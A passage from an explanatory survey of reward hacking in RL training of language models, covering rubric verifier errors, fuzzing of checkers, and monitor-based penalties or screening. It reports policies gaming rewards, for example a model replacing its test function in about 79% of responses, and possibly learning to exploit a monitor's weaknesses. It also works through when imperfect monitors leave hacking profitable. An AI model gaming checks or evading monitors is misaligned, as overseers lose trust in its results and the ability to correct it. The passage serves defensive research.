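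A rubric-based reward can fail because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To find verifier errors, they have a panel of three stronger models apply the same rubric to the same responses. To find gaps in the rubric, they ask strong judges to compare responses both with and without it.

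One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Every 25 steps, it took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its verifier and measured the share that all three members of a panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

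The harm also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept improving.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error were much the same. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related statement. Limiting each criterion to a single requirement might prevent some errors of the first type.

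Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using the panel. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were when the policy saw only the question. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

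Using a better verifier did not correct the flaws in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics may explain this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding something undesirable. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an agent sacrifices whatever the proxy omits. However, the evidence is correlational, it comes from a single run of each configuration, and both sets of judges were language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two possible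 remedies: updating the rubrics during training and adding criteria that penalise unwanted behaviour.

### Testing a check before training

A developer can search a programmed check for loopholes before training a policy on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by adapting fuzzing, which tests software with many automatically generated inputs. The adapted method makes answers wrong in known ways, then runs them through both the check and a stricter version. Any answer that only the original check accepts is a possible exploit.

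Ray first tried this on checkers with deliberate faults. A maths checker that accepted the first number in a response passed 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance as well reduced it to zero. A code checker that accepted printed output as proof of success passed 55% of wrong programs. Rejecting printed output reduced this to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

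The method also revealed a weakness in math-verify, an open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct value in passing without giving it as a marked final answer. Ray treats this as a mismatch with the stricter rule, which math-verify was never designed to enforce. A checker built on SymPy, an algebra library, accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with math-verify's 90%.

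Ray chose both the faults and the stricter checks, and did not train a language model. The error rates therefore show that fuzzing finds the faults it looks for, but not how common those faults are. Other audits suggest that released checks have serious faults. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit in which the verifiers for MathConstruct, a mathematics benchmark, accepted all 127 invalid answers tried on them.

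Testing a check only on wrong answers will not reveal the correct answers it rejects. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends running the untrained model's outputs through the check and looking for legitimate work among those rejected. In the paper's training data for agents, 26 of 71 successful attempts that the check had marked as rule violations involved such mistaken rejections.

### Intervening when a monitor detects hacking

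Some loopholes will survive testing, so a developer may also need to respond to hacks during training. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. The model could replace the function that tested its code with one it wrote. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO without intervention, it hacked in about 79%.

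A monitor checked each response for hacking. In some runs, flagged responses received a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. Other runs screened out flagged responses so that they did not affect the weights. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking near zero and screening kept it to 0.9%. Policies trained with either method also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

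A penalty for hacking can fail if the monitor misses too many hacks. If a successful hack earns a reward of 1, the monitor catches a share c of hacks, and each caught hack loses P, then hacking earns 1 − cP on average. GRPO still reinforces hacking if this exceeds the policy's average reward. If that average is 0.2 and P is 1, a monitor that catches 90% of hacks leaves them earning 0.1, which discourages them, but one that catches 70% leaves them earning 0.3, which reinforces them. With the 70% monitor, raising P to 1.2 would reduce the average reward for hacking to 0.16, but would also increase the penalty for every false alarm.

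The researchers simulated imperfect monitors by randomly reversing some of the perfect monitor's verdicts. When the monitor was 90% accurate, penalties still left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of three runs failed. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) prevented hacking completely when combined with penalties, even though it was only 80% accurate during training. The type of mistake may therefore matter more than the number of mistakes, but three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

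A language-model judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks during training, but it also raised many false alarms, and its accuracy was only about 50%. It gave some protection when used to penalise responses, but failed in two of three runs when used to screen them out. The false alarms made the policy worse at programming in both cases. In general, screening reduced programming performance by 2.3 points less than penalties did, but it more often allowed hacking to take over. When a monitor removes most responses, the few hacks it misses make up a large part of each update. In some failed runs the monitor also became less accurate over time, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

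The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor. They instructed the policy to exploit loopholes during training and removed the instruction afterwards, hoping the policy would hack only when told to. This gave modest protection on average, but some policies still hacked almost constantly without the instruction.

A developer can also base penalties on random audits of accepted responses, like those that Moya and colleagues used. Suppose the developer audits one in ten and subtracts 10 points from each hack found. A hack that earned 1 point then earns 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 on average, the same as if the developer had audited every response and subtracted 1 point from each hack. But rare, large penalties make individual updates noisy. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that, if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the average update depends only on each response's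 chance of an audit and the correction it receives. Auditing responses in related groups therefore changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction.

### Which errors each method removes

| Method | Reduces | Leaves | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic ensemble | errors that differ between reward models | errors they share | several reward models |
| Retraining | errors on the policy's new responses | errors in the labels | new comparisons every round |
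| Bounded score | the gain from extreme scores | wrong rankings | a reference response, for the sigmoid version |
| Rubric | reliance on one overall judgement | omitted criteria and verifier errors | a rubric for each prompt and a strong verifier |
| Testing a check | loopholes that the tester anticipates | other loopholes | wrong answers, and correct ones to detect overstrictness |
| Penalties or screening | hacks that the monitor catches | hacks that it misses | a monitor |

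Ensembles and bounded scores are the easiest to add because they need no new labels. For the same reason, they can't correct a mistaken preference shared by all the existing comparisons. Retraining on better new labels can correct it, and so can a monitor if somebody already knows what the hack looks like.

Some of these methods work better on learned rewards and others on programmed ones. Bounding or ensembling the score of a pass/fail program achieves nothing. Testing the program is more useful, because a developer can rewrite a faulty rule. Retraining a reward model on examples of a hack is less certain to work, since the model may still overrate a slightly different version.
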